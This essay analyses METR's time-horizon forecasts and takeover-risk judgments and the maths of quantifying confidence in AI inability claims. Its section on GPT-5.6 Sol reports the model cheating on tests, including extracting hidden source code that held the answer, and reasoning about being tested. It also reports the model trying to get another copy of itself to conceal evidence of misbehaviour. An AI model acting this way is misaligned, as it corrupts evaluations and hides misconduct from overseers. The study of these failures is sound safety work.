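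Anthropic's results show how hard it is to recognise a break. On the new suite, METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 11 hours 59 minutes, which looks like a jump. But METR found that the score fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose text and solutions are public, and attributed the difference almost entirely to a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the good results on them are genuine. The new model's lead over its predecessor is therefore either more than twofold or about a third, depending on a few tasks. (The figure for Opus 4.5 predates the curve-fitting correction, so the real lead is probably a little larger in both cases.)

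METR's argument would also have been much harder to apply to Anthropic's models because of their measured intervals. On the old suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. A forecast that started from the upper end would have exceeded METR's 20-hour limit even with no growth.

### Was the risk low?

METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover involving on-trend OpenAI models was "very low" for the six months. The assessment did not cover biological or chemical weapons, other misuse, or sabotage by AI systems within AI companies. METR thought a convincing assessment of such sabotage might require working much more closely with the developer.

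No AI takeover happened in the six months, but that is weak evidence for METR's conclusion that the risk was "very low". Even if the risk had been 5%, which almost everyone would consider intolerable, there would still have been a 95% chance of no takeover. METR also gave no number for "very low", so nobody can score its conclusion as a forecast.

A better test is whether OpenAI's models acquired the two abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. If that is right, its less capable predecessors probably would not either, which supports the part of the November assessment about AI research. This support is limited because METR made both judgments and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI for the June one. The June conclusion is also not direct evidence about rogue replication,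 which requires different skills.

One of METR's reasons went out of date during the six months. In November it had cited its own trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, found that newer models materially sped programmers up. METR could no longer measure the speedup reliably, because some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to make the work faster, and others were using several AI agents at once. A material speedup may still be far short of tenfold. But a forecast of test scores can be correct while the relationship between those scores and real work changes.

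The three questions can have different answers because METR's argument had several parts. If rogue replication required a time horizon of 100 hours, the bound could have failed badly without making the conclusion wrong. If a model with a six-hour time horizon could replicate with the help of a human accomplice, the conclusion would have been wrong even though the bound held.

### When the tests run out

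By the time METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could no longer get a usable time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
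| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice between failure and success changes the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20, compared with only 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

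Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can make an inability claim look stronger than it is, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out avoids both errors, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many of the long tasks that METR would have had no data for several of the most informative ones.

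The estimates are this sensitive because METR has too few long tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours, and human test-takers have provided completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. METR estimates the times for the other 26, and according to its analysis, about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. When a model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the success curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends on how steeply the curve was falling before the data ended.

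For example, suppose a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 14 of twenty 16-hour tasks (70%). A logistic curve through those two points, the kind METR uses, crosses 50% at about 49 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the model solved two more of the 16-hour tasks, its success rate on them would be 80% and its time horizon would nearly quadruple, to about 189 hours.

Results on easy tasks can also distort the time-horizon estimate. In one check, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon paper had already warned, in a note for METR (2026), that many people overstate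 the precision of these measurements.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The old task suite had a lower limit. In November METR estimated that limit by scoring a hypothetical model that matched the best result of any model on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore close to the longest time horizon the suite could measure, and a model that exceeded the forecast might not have produced a clear result.

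The same problem makes it hard to say whether the November forecast succeeded. METR had allowed for OpenAI having a model internally 60 days before releasing it. Assuming the same gap, a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in late June, could have existed inside OpenAI in late April. That model would have been within the forecast's bound if its time horizon was 11.3 hours, but far beyond it if the horizon was 71 or 270 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a model existed then, and METR's tests cannot establish which figure is most accurate.

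METR could not repeat the November argument with these measurements. Even its usual method puts the upper end of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol at 40 hours, twice the 20-hour limit, before allowing for growth. Seven more months of the growth implied by the November calculation would take that upper end past 90 hours. METR would then have to explain why a model with a 90-hour time horizon would still not be capable enough to be dangerous, and the old comparison with tasks of about 20 hours doesn't show that.

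In November, METR used its measurement to check that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend. In June, without a reliable measurement, METR used the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgment was reasonable given the available evidence, but relying partly on the trend to judge whether a model is on trend makes a break in the trend easier to miss.

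The argument that a model is not deliberately underperforming also weakens as models improve. In November METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was hiding its abilities, partly because the model was too unreliable on long tasks to do so without leaving evidence. By June METR was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the tests it was taking. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, but warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

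METR is working on longer tasks because even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by February. New tasks would give later forecasts a better starting point, but they would also change the scale again, as the January suite did. Forecasters would then need to run older models on the new tasks before comparing a prediction made on one suite with a result from another.

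## How far do current forecasts fall short of a stated risk tolerance?

If METR's method was sound and the trend held, its November forecast had a 1 in 40 chance of being exceeded. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year is 250 times smaller, but it refers to the chance that people are harmed, while the 1 in 40 is the chance that a capability arrives. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how often the capability would lead to harm. The calculation below uses illustrative inputs, several of them invented, so it is useful mainly for showing how the results change with the inputs.

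### From a limit on harm to a limit on error

Let *T* be the tolerated yearly probability that a model causes a certain harm. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability although its developer claims it does not, and *h* the yearly chance of the harm if it does. If a model without the capability adds no risk, the yearly risk is *q* times *h*, and the developer meets the tolerance only if

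$$q\,h\le T\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\le\frac{T}{h}$$

With *h* at 1%, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows *q* to be 1%. The developer then needs to be 99% confident in the inability claim, not 99.99%. A tolerance of 1 in a million allows a *q* of only 1 in 10,000. A well-calibrated forecast with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded misses these limits by factors of 2.5 and 250. The largest *q* allowed depends heavily on *h*:

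| Tolerance per year | *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

If one tolerance covers five dangers equally, each claim gets a fifth of *T*, and every figure in the table shrinks fivefold.

### How uncertain is the chance of harm?

Test scores alone cannot determine *h*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. Somebody also has to estimate the other inputs, including who would attack and how often they would succeed.

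The most detailed public estimates concern biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. This raises the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

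Two surveys found similar increases in forecast outbreak risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It asked about an imagined trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI help. The median forecast of a major outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if half did.

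In all three cases the capability adds roughly one percentage point, so 1% is a reasonable illustrative value of *h* for this danger. But the estimates are not independent, because Bridget Williams worked on both surveys and Righetti also worked on the first, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

The risk without AI is 0.15% to 0.3% a year, already 15 to 30 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, so the tolerance makes sense here only as a limit on the risk that a model adds. It is also not especially strict. Righetti estimates that the capability would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, so a developer with a *q* of 1% would still add 120 expected deaths a year.

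These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with the capability runs from 0.15% to 13%. If all of that risk counts as *h*, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 limits *q* to about 7% at the low end of the interval and less than 0.1% at the high end. A 2.5% chance of error would be well within the first limit but more than 30 times the second. Individual forecasters disagree even more. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, the middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after respondents saw the results of a real trial and each other's forecasts, but people can converge after seeing each other's answers without becoming more accurate.

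Forecasters also greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the real trial. They expected 27% of the novices using AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did, slightly fewer than among those with only internet access. A Forecasting Research Institute survey found an error in the other direction. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A developer who relied on the written test alone would probably overestimate *h*, and one who relied on the laboratory trial alone might underestimate it for newer models.

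*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that convert benchmark scores into expected yearly losses from cyberattacks. The experts' estimates became more uncertain as the assumed AI capability rose, because nobody had yet observed systems that capable. An inability claim needs *h* for such a system, which the developer says does not exist. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at present.

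Even a wide interval around *h* may be too narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the experts' intervals express their uncertainty within the bounds of the risk model. The intervals therefore don't account for routes to harm that the model leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A developer who relies on a lower bound for *h* will accept too large a *q* if the true *h* is higher.

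Jackson and colleagues also note that most risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Suppose an attack has five steps and the average chance of success at each is 50%. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But if the model is equally likely to be good at every step, with a 90% chance of success at each, or bad at every step, with a 10% chance, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time, even though the average per step is still 50%. Estimating the dependencies is laborious because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters.

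A developer who is unsure about *h* should use its average rather than its median. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the median is 1% but the average is 3.7%. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, using the average lowers the largest acceptable *q* from 1% to about 0.27%.

### The shape of the tail

If a developer accepts that *h* is 1% and wants a forecast that meets the stricter tolerance, it needs the 99.99th percentile of the next model's time horizon. Forecasters usually publish the 97.5th, so the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate the 99.99th.

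Take a forecast with a median of 5 hours, which is invented, and a 97.5th percentile of 13.4 hours, which is METR's bound for April 2026. The ratio between them is 2.68. If the forecast is symmetric on a scale where every doubling has the same height, any higher percentile *p* is

$$5\times 2.68^{\,k_p/k_{97.5}}\ \text{hours}$$

where $k_p$ is a multiplier from standard tables that depends on the assumed shape. For a bell curve, the *normal distribution*, the multipliers for the 97.5th and 99.99th percentiles are 1.96 and 3.72. The 99.99th percentile is then about 32 hours.

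A bell curve is appropriate if the forecaster knows how widely models scatter around the trend. A forecaster who has to estimate the scatter from a few models should use *Student's t distribution*, which assigns a higher probability to large errors. For a straight line fitted to *n* models, the distribution has *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, and its tails get heavier as that number falls. With five models, the multipliers are 3.18 and 22.2, and the 99.99th percentile is about 4,850 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

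| Percentile | Chance of exceeding it | Normal | Student's t, ten models | Student's t, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 1 in 40 | 13.4 hours | 13.4 hours | 13.4 hours |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | 16 hours | 17 hours | 20 hours |
| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | 24 hours | 34 hours | 118 hours |
| 99.99th | 1 in 10,000 | 32 hours | 79 hours | 4,850 hours |

All three forecasts have the same median and the same published bound. The choice of distribution shape changes the resulting limit by only a few hours for the looser tolerance, which needs the 99th percentile, but by a factor of 150 for the stricter one. If a developer trusts the bell curve and sets its limit at 32 hours, but the five-model column is right, the chance of exceeding that limit is about 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 10,000.

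Five models is a realistic number, since recent trends often rest on little data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, METR based its first suggestion that progress sped up in 2024 on only six data points.

The next model is unlikely to have a time horizon of 4,850 hours, because computing budgets and training times limit how much a developer can achieve in six months. Someone who knows the developer's plans could reasonably argue for a thinner tail on these grounds. But the estimate of the 99.99th percentile would then depend mostly on that argument, since the forecasting record contains almost no information about errors so rare.

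### How many forecasts would it take to check?

A forecaster could avoid assuming a shape by checking past forecasts against outcomes. By the rule of three, *n* independent forecasts without a miss support a miss rate of about 3/*n*. If a forecaster makes two six-month forecasts a year, one after the other, the required record is very long:

| Miss rate to support | Forecasts needed without a miss | Time at two a year |
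|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 60 years |
| 1% | 300 | 150 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 years |

A single miss would raise the number of forecasts needed from 300 to about 470. METR had been making such projections for about eight months when it published its November forecast, long enough to complete one six-month forecast.

Existing records fall far short of these numbers. Howe could train small models at will, and 39 of the 40 intervals in the four tests contained the outcome. Even if all 40 count as one sample, the record supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 11%. For real agent benchmarks, only two 95% intervals from February 2025 can be checked, and in one case a model reached the target before the interval began. If each interval had a 2.5% chance of missing on that side and the two were independent, the chance of at least one such miss was about 5%. This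 is a reason to doubt the intervals, but two forecasts are too few to settle the matter.

Forecasts about successive AI models are also not independent. Developers build each model with many of the same methods and much of the same data as the last. Forecasters extend the same trend line each time, and if they issue a new six-month forecast every month, consecutive forecasts overlap by five months. METR notes that the uncertainties in its time horizon measurements are highly correlated between models, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

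When the trend changes, many forecasts are wrong for the same reason. METR's original doubling time of seven months implies growth of about 3.3-fold a year, while its later estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 implies about 17-fold. If a forecaster had issued twelve monthly forecasts at the old rate, starting when the new one took hold, all twelve would have been too low, but together they would have been evidence of only one change in the trend.

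Statisticians have an approximate way to discount such a record. If the misses in any two of *n* forecasts have correlation *ρ*, the record is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 forecasts are worth about 10, and no number of further forecasts can raise the total above 10. Ten independent forecasts without a miss support a miss rate below only about 26%. To support 1%, the correlation would have to be below about 1 in 300, however many forecasts there were.

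Forecasting many benchmarks at once would add data faster, but capabilities rise together, so the forecasts would tend to be wrong at the same time. Howe's conformal intervals do not solve the problem either, because guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with them takes 9,999 calibration cases and requires the new model to be of the same kind as the old ones.

A forecaster can check the middle of the distribution with a few dozen forecasts and extend the result to the tail by assuming a shape for the distribution. But the forecaster then faces the same choice between 32 and 4,850 hours.

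### The floor set by trend breaks

So far the trend has been allowed to hold. As in the earlier formula for METR's forecast, let *b* be the chance of a trend break and *e* the chance that a break takes a model past the dangerous level. If *m* is the chance that a model passes that level although the trend holds, then

$$q=b\,e+(1-b)\,m$$

A better forecast of the trend lowers *m*, but *q* cannot fall below *b* times *e*. With the invented values used earlier, 10% for *b* and 50% for *e*, this floor is 5%. Reducing *m* from 2.5% to 0.01% therefore lowers *q* only from 7.25% to 5.01%. The floor is five times the limit for the looser tolerance and 500 times the limit for the stricter one.

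METR's series goes back to 2019 and contains one break, when progress sped up in 2024. One break in about 14 half-year periods suggests a *b* of roughly 7%, but with so little data the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%. At the low end, with *e* still at 50%, the floor is about 0.1%. That is well within the limit for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but nine times too high for 1 in a million. To meet the stricter tolerance, breaks would have to occur less than once in 5,000 half-year periods, and seven years of data cannot establish a rate that low.

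The value of *e* depends on how large breaks are. If a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months but they double every 89 days, models reach about 2.3 times the forecast after six months and 5.2 times after a year. The margin in this example is 2.68 (13.4 hours divided by 5 hours), so such a break would bring a typical model close to the dangerous level within six months and well past it within a year.

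Developers can estimate *b* better than outsiders because they know whether they are about to use far more computing power or a new training method. METR hopes to work with them to assess such plans and detect breaks early. Inside knowledge might justify a *b* of 1% or 2% for a particular half-year, which could be low enough for the looser tolerance. It seems unlikely to justify 1 in 5,000, because a developer may not know how well a new method works until it has tried it.

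### What would shrink the gap?

Putting the pieces together, the added yearly risk is

$$h\,\big[\,b\,e+(1-b)\,m\,\big]$$

Developers can try to lower each term. The table starts from the values above, assumes that danger begins at a time horizon of 13.4 hours, and uses the bell curve, the most favourable of the three shapes. The last two columns give the added risk as a multiple of each tolerance, so any value above 1 means the risk exceeds that tolerance.

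| Change | *q* | *h* | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Multiple of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25% | 1% | 7.3 | 725 |
| Perfect forecast of the trend | 5.0% | 1% | 5.0 | 500 |
| Margin doubled | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Forecast period cut to three months | 2.4% | 1% | 2.4 | 240 |
| Monthly tests | 1.3% (equivalent) | 1% | 1.3 | 130 |
| Safeguards that remove 90% of the harm | 7.25% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 73 |
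| Doubled margin, monthly tests and safeguards | 0.44% (equivalent) | 0.1% | 0.04 | 4.4 |

A larger margin requires stopping or adding safeguards sooner, because a developer cannot change the level at which danger begins. To double the margin, the developer would act when the median forecast reached 2.5 hours instead of 5. That would almost eliminate misses while the trend holds and protect against smaller breaks in the trend. The table assumes that each doubling of the margin halves *e*. Under that invented rule, lowering the floor to 1% with margins alone would mean acting at a median forecast of 1 hour. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would mean acting at 36 seconds, which would rule out almost any useful model.

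**Shorter forecast periods.** A three-month forecast leaves half as much time for a break as a six-month one. If time horizons double every seven months, it also lowers the median forecast to about 3.7 hours, which widens the margin from 2.7-fold to 3.6-fold. This calculation keeps the same spread, because much of the spread comes from measuring the current model. But when the developer renews the claim three months later, the median forecast is back at 5 hours and *q* rises from 2.4% to 4.9%. Shorter periods therefore help only while models are still well below the dangerous level. The shorter exposure itself brings no gain, because a quarter of a year has only a quarter of the yearly tolerance.

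**More frequent testing** can limit how long a capability goes unnoticed, though it does not make the capability less likely to appear. If a capability appears at a random moment and a monthly test finds it, it has been present for half a month on average, or a twelfth of the six-month period. In the table, the risk falls to 17.5% of its original value, on the assumption that tests miss one capability in ten for the whole period. Without those misses, it would fall to about 8%.

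This works only if the developer can withdraw the model at once, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The tests also have to be hard enough. If a task suite is as close to saturation as METR's was in February, a developer could test every week and still not know whether a model had passed 13.4 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast of the chance of a major epidemic was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against attempts to bypass their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Against a baseline of 0.3%, the added risk falls from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, a reduction of about 90%. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one median from another, and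 it relies on forecasts, not measurements, of how well the safeguards would work. An AI developer also cannot require other companies to screen.

Even so, safeguards are the only change in the table that meets the looser tolerance on its own. They reduce the harm from every kind of forecasting error, including trend breaks, whereas a better forecast of the trend does not lower the minimum risk set by trend breaks.

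Combining a doubled margin, monthly tests and safeguards brings the added risk to about 4.4 in a million, which is well below the looser tolerance but above the stricter one. The estimate comes from multiplying the reductions together, which is valid only if the measures fail independently. A new way of prompting a model could both bring out an ability that the tests had missed and get around the safeguards. If the safeguards failed completely in one in ten of the cases where the capability was present and undetected, the risk would nearly double, to about 8 in a million.

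## Can an inability claim honestly carry a numerical confidence?

The risk figures above all depend on *q*, the chance that a model has a dangerous capability its developer claims it lacks. To use the formula for a real model, a developer has to state the probability that its own inability claim is wrong. Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can give such a number honestly.

### What a number adds

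A numerical confidence lets outsiders compare a claim with a tolerance. If the tolerance requires 99% confidence, as in the earlier example, a developer that is 95% confident has five times the permitted chance of being wrong. Outsiders couldn't tell this from the phrase "highly confident", which the developer could fairly use at either level.

Numbers also allow scoring. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened receives a penalty of −ln *p*. Suppose a developer privately thinks that its claim is 90% likely to be true. If it reports 90%, its expected penalty is

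$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

If the developer reports 99.99%, its expected penalty is about 0.92. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty, so a developer that exaggerates will build up a worse record over many claims.

Setting a number in advance also makes it harder to change the standard once the results are known. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only on the answers that suggested danger. If it had asked for probabilities and announced beforehand what average would be too high, it would have had less freedom to reinterpret the answers.

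Barrett and colleagues add that a developer could use a number to judge when it has done enough safety work. Frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's software standard, so each developer decides for itself.

### The cyber inability template

The main attempt to put a number on an inability case started from Goemans and colleagues' template. Its top claim about cyberattacks is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk. The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones.

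For conventional attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways a model could cause harm and specifies an attacker, a method and a target for each. For example, the model might help a technically skilled non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for each attack and tests the model on them, with the model working alone, under human supervision, or as an assistant to people.

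The half of the template that covers novel attacks is not strictly about inability. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the developer has to show that it would notice such attacks, revise the safety case and respond effectively.

Each step can have *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might not follow from its evidence. Goemans and colleagues list them but don't assign them probabilities. They also describe the acceptable level of risk in words rather than numbers, which they call the most intellectually honest approach given current methods. In their view, linking test results to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve.

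### Why seven claims need 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a confidence anyway, using Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds a logically valid argument from strong evidence. Critics then look for defeaters, which the developer resolves or accepts as residual risks. Nobody calculates probabilities until the argument has passed these checks.

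Barrett and colleagues applied the calculation to a small part of the case, the claim that a developer would detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim is about the developer's response, not test scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any argument in which every part must hold. The response has three steps: detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five, and shutting the model down within one more. Each step needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic, which makes six components. The seventh is the claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

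If the seven components have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_7$ and are independent, the *product* rule gives the overall confidence as

$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_7$$

The *sum of doubts* rule adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1:

$$\text{confidence}\ge 1-\big[(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)+\dots+(1-p_7)\big]$$

Barrett and colleagues write that this rule also assumes independence, but the lower bound holds without that assumption, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

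With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90% for the seven components, the product rule gives an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the rule that sums them gives a lower bound of zero. For that rule to guarantee 95% overall, the doubts can total at most 5%, which means a confidence of about 99.3% in each component if the doubt is split equally. The product rule requires almost the same confidence, because the seventh root of 0.95 is 0.9927.

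The same sum can be extended to stricter targets and longer arguments:

| Overall confidence | Doubt allowed per component, 7 components | Doubt allowed per component, 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

An overall confidence of 99.99% requires 99.9986% confidence in each of the seven components. One component is the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day of learning that its safety case had failed. Confidence of 99.9986% means being right 69,999 times out of 70,000, and no expert has such a record on judgments of this kind.

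The calculation is more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. In another illustration, resolving a doubt about detection raises confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85% and overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Resolving a doubt about the shutdown raises confidence in that evidence from 80% to 90%, but overall confidence only to 20%. A developer with time to investigate one doubt should start with detection, unless resolving that doubt would take much more work. The ranking can be right even if the overall figures are wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for such comparisons.

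Under both rules, a developer that writes down an eighth assumption lowers its calculated confidence, even though the argument already depended on that assumption. Assurance 2.0 allows an assessor to correct for this by hand, but the total then depends partly on which correction the assessor chooses.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument. A developer might have two separate arguments for the same claim, such as automated tests that the model failed and a study in which people gained nothing from using the model. If each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But both may assume that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If that shared assumption accounts for two of each argument's ten percentage points, the chance that both arguments fail is about 2.7%, and the combined confidence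 is 97.3% instead of 99%.

### A panel of language models

Someone also has to estimate the probability of each component. In the *Delphi method*, experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds and stopped early if its estimates were close together. The final average gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed little between rounds.

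They tested the panel on 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions had known answers but dated from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the website's users, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The comparison somewhat favoured the users, since their forecasts could include months of later news.

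Good calibration is not enough, however. If 40% of the answers are "yes", a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help with any single question. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the website's users, but a safety case needs extreme ones. By the rule of three, checking that a panel's 99.3% confidence is justified would take about 420 independent claims rated that highly, all of which turned out to be true.

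Fifty copies of one model do not give fifty independent estimates, because they share training data and mistakes. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore fairly reproducible, but its answers could still be consistently too high or too low.

The panel then estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 73% for the possibility that attackers' own data could undermine the evaluation. If these figures were right, the chance that none of the eight holds would be at most 27%, and only about 1 in 3,700 if the defeaters were independent. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters before relying on such a case. Many of the defeaters have no date on which anyone will learn whether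 they hold, unlike the Metaculus questions.

### Starting from beliefs that an assessor can defend

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about an unknown quantity, and updates it with test results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of values, and few assessors could justify all of those probabilities. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then considers every prior consistent with them and reports the least favourable conclusion.

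Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the method for safety software. It can be applied to inability claims by letting a model's success at a dangerous task take the place of a software failure. Suppose a developer wants to show that the success rate is at most *b*, 1 in 1,000. From earlier evidence it can defend a confidence *θ* of 75% that the rate is at most *ε*, 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000, where the model would break the limit but be as hard as possible to catch. After *n* failed runs, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

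$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Starting from 75%, confidence in the inability claim reaches 95% after about 2,050 failed runs. A developer that could justify only 50% at the start would need about 3,270. The result depends on the starting belief, which is stated, so a critic who rejects 75% can recalculate with another figure.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the worst-case chance that a system gets through its next *m* uses without a failure. By this formula, with the same starting belief and 3,000 runs without a success, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in its next 1,000 attempts could be up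 to 12%.

### When all the runs fail for the same reason

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption. Their statistical model has one number for how often the software fails and another for how likely one failure is to follow another. In the extreme case every test has the same outcome as the first, so ten thousand tests provide no more information than one. Software that fails slightly more often than 1 in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

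They found that if an assessor gives any probability at all to such positive correlation, the worst-case confidence rises with the first passed tests, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability*, Salako and Zhao show that there is an exception if the assessor has some confidence *θ* that the software has no faults whatever. The worst-case confidence then rises to a ceiling of

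$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-b)\,\varphi}$$

where *φ* is the prior probability of positive correlation.

The table applies their formulas to the developer above, with a 1% prior probability that the runs are positively correlated. In the last column, the developer is 75% confident that the model's success rate is exactly zero.

| Failed runs | Independent runs | 1% chance of correlation | 1% chance of correlation, zero rate possible |
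|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.999% | 34% | 98.7% |

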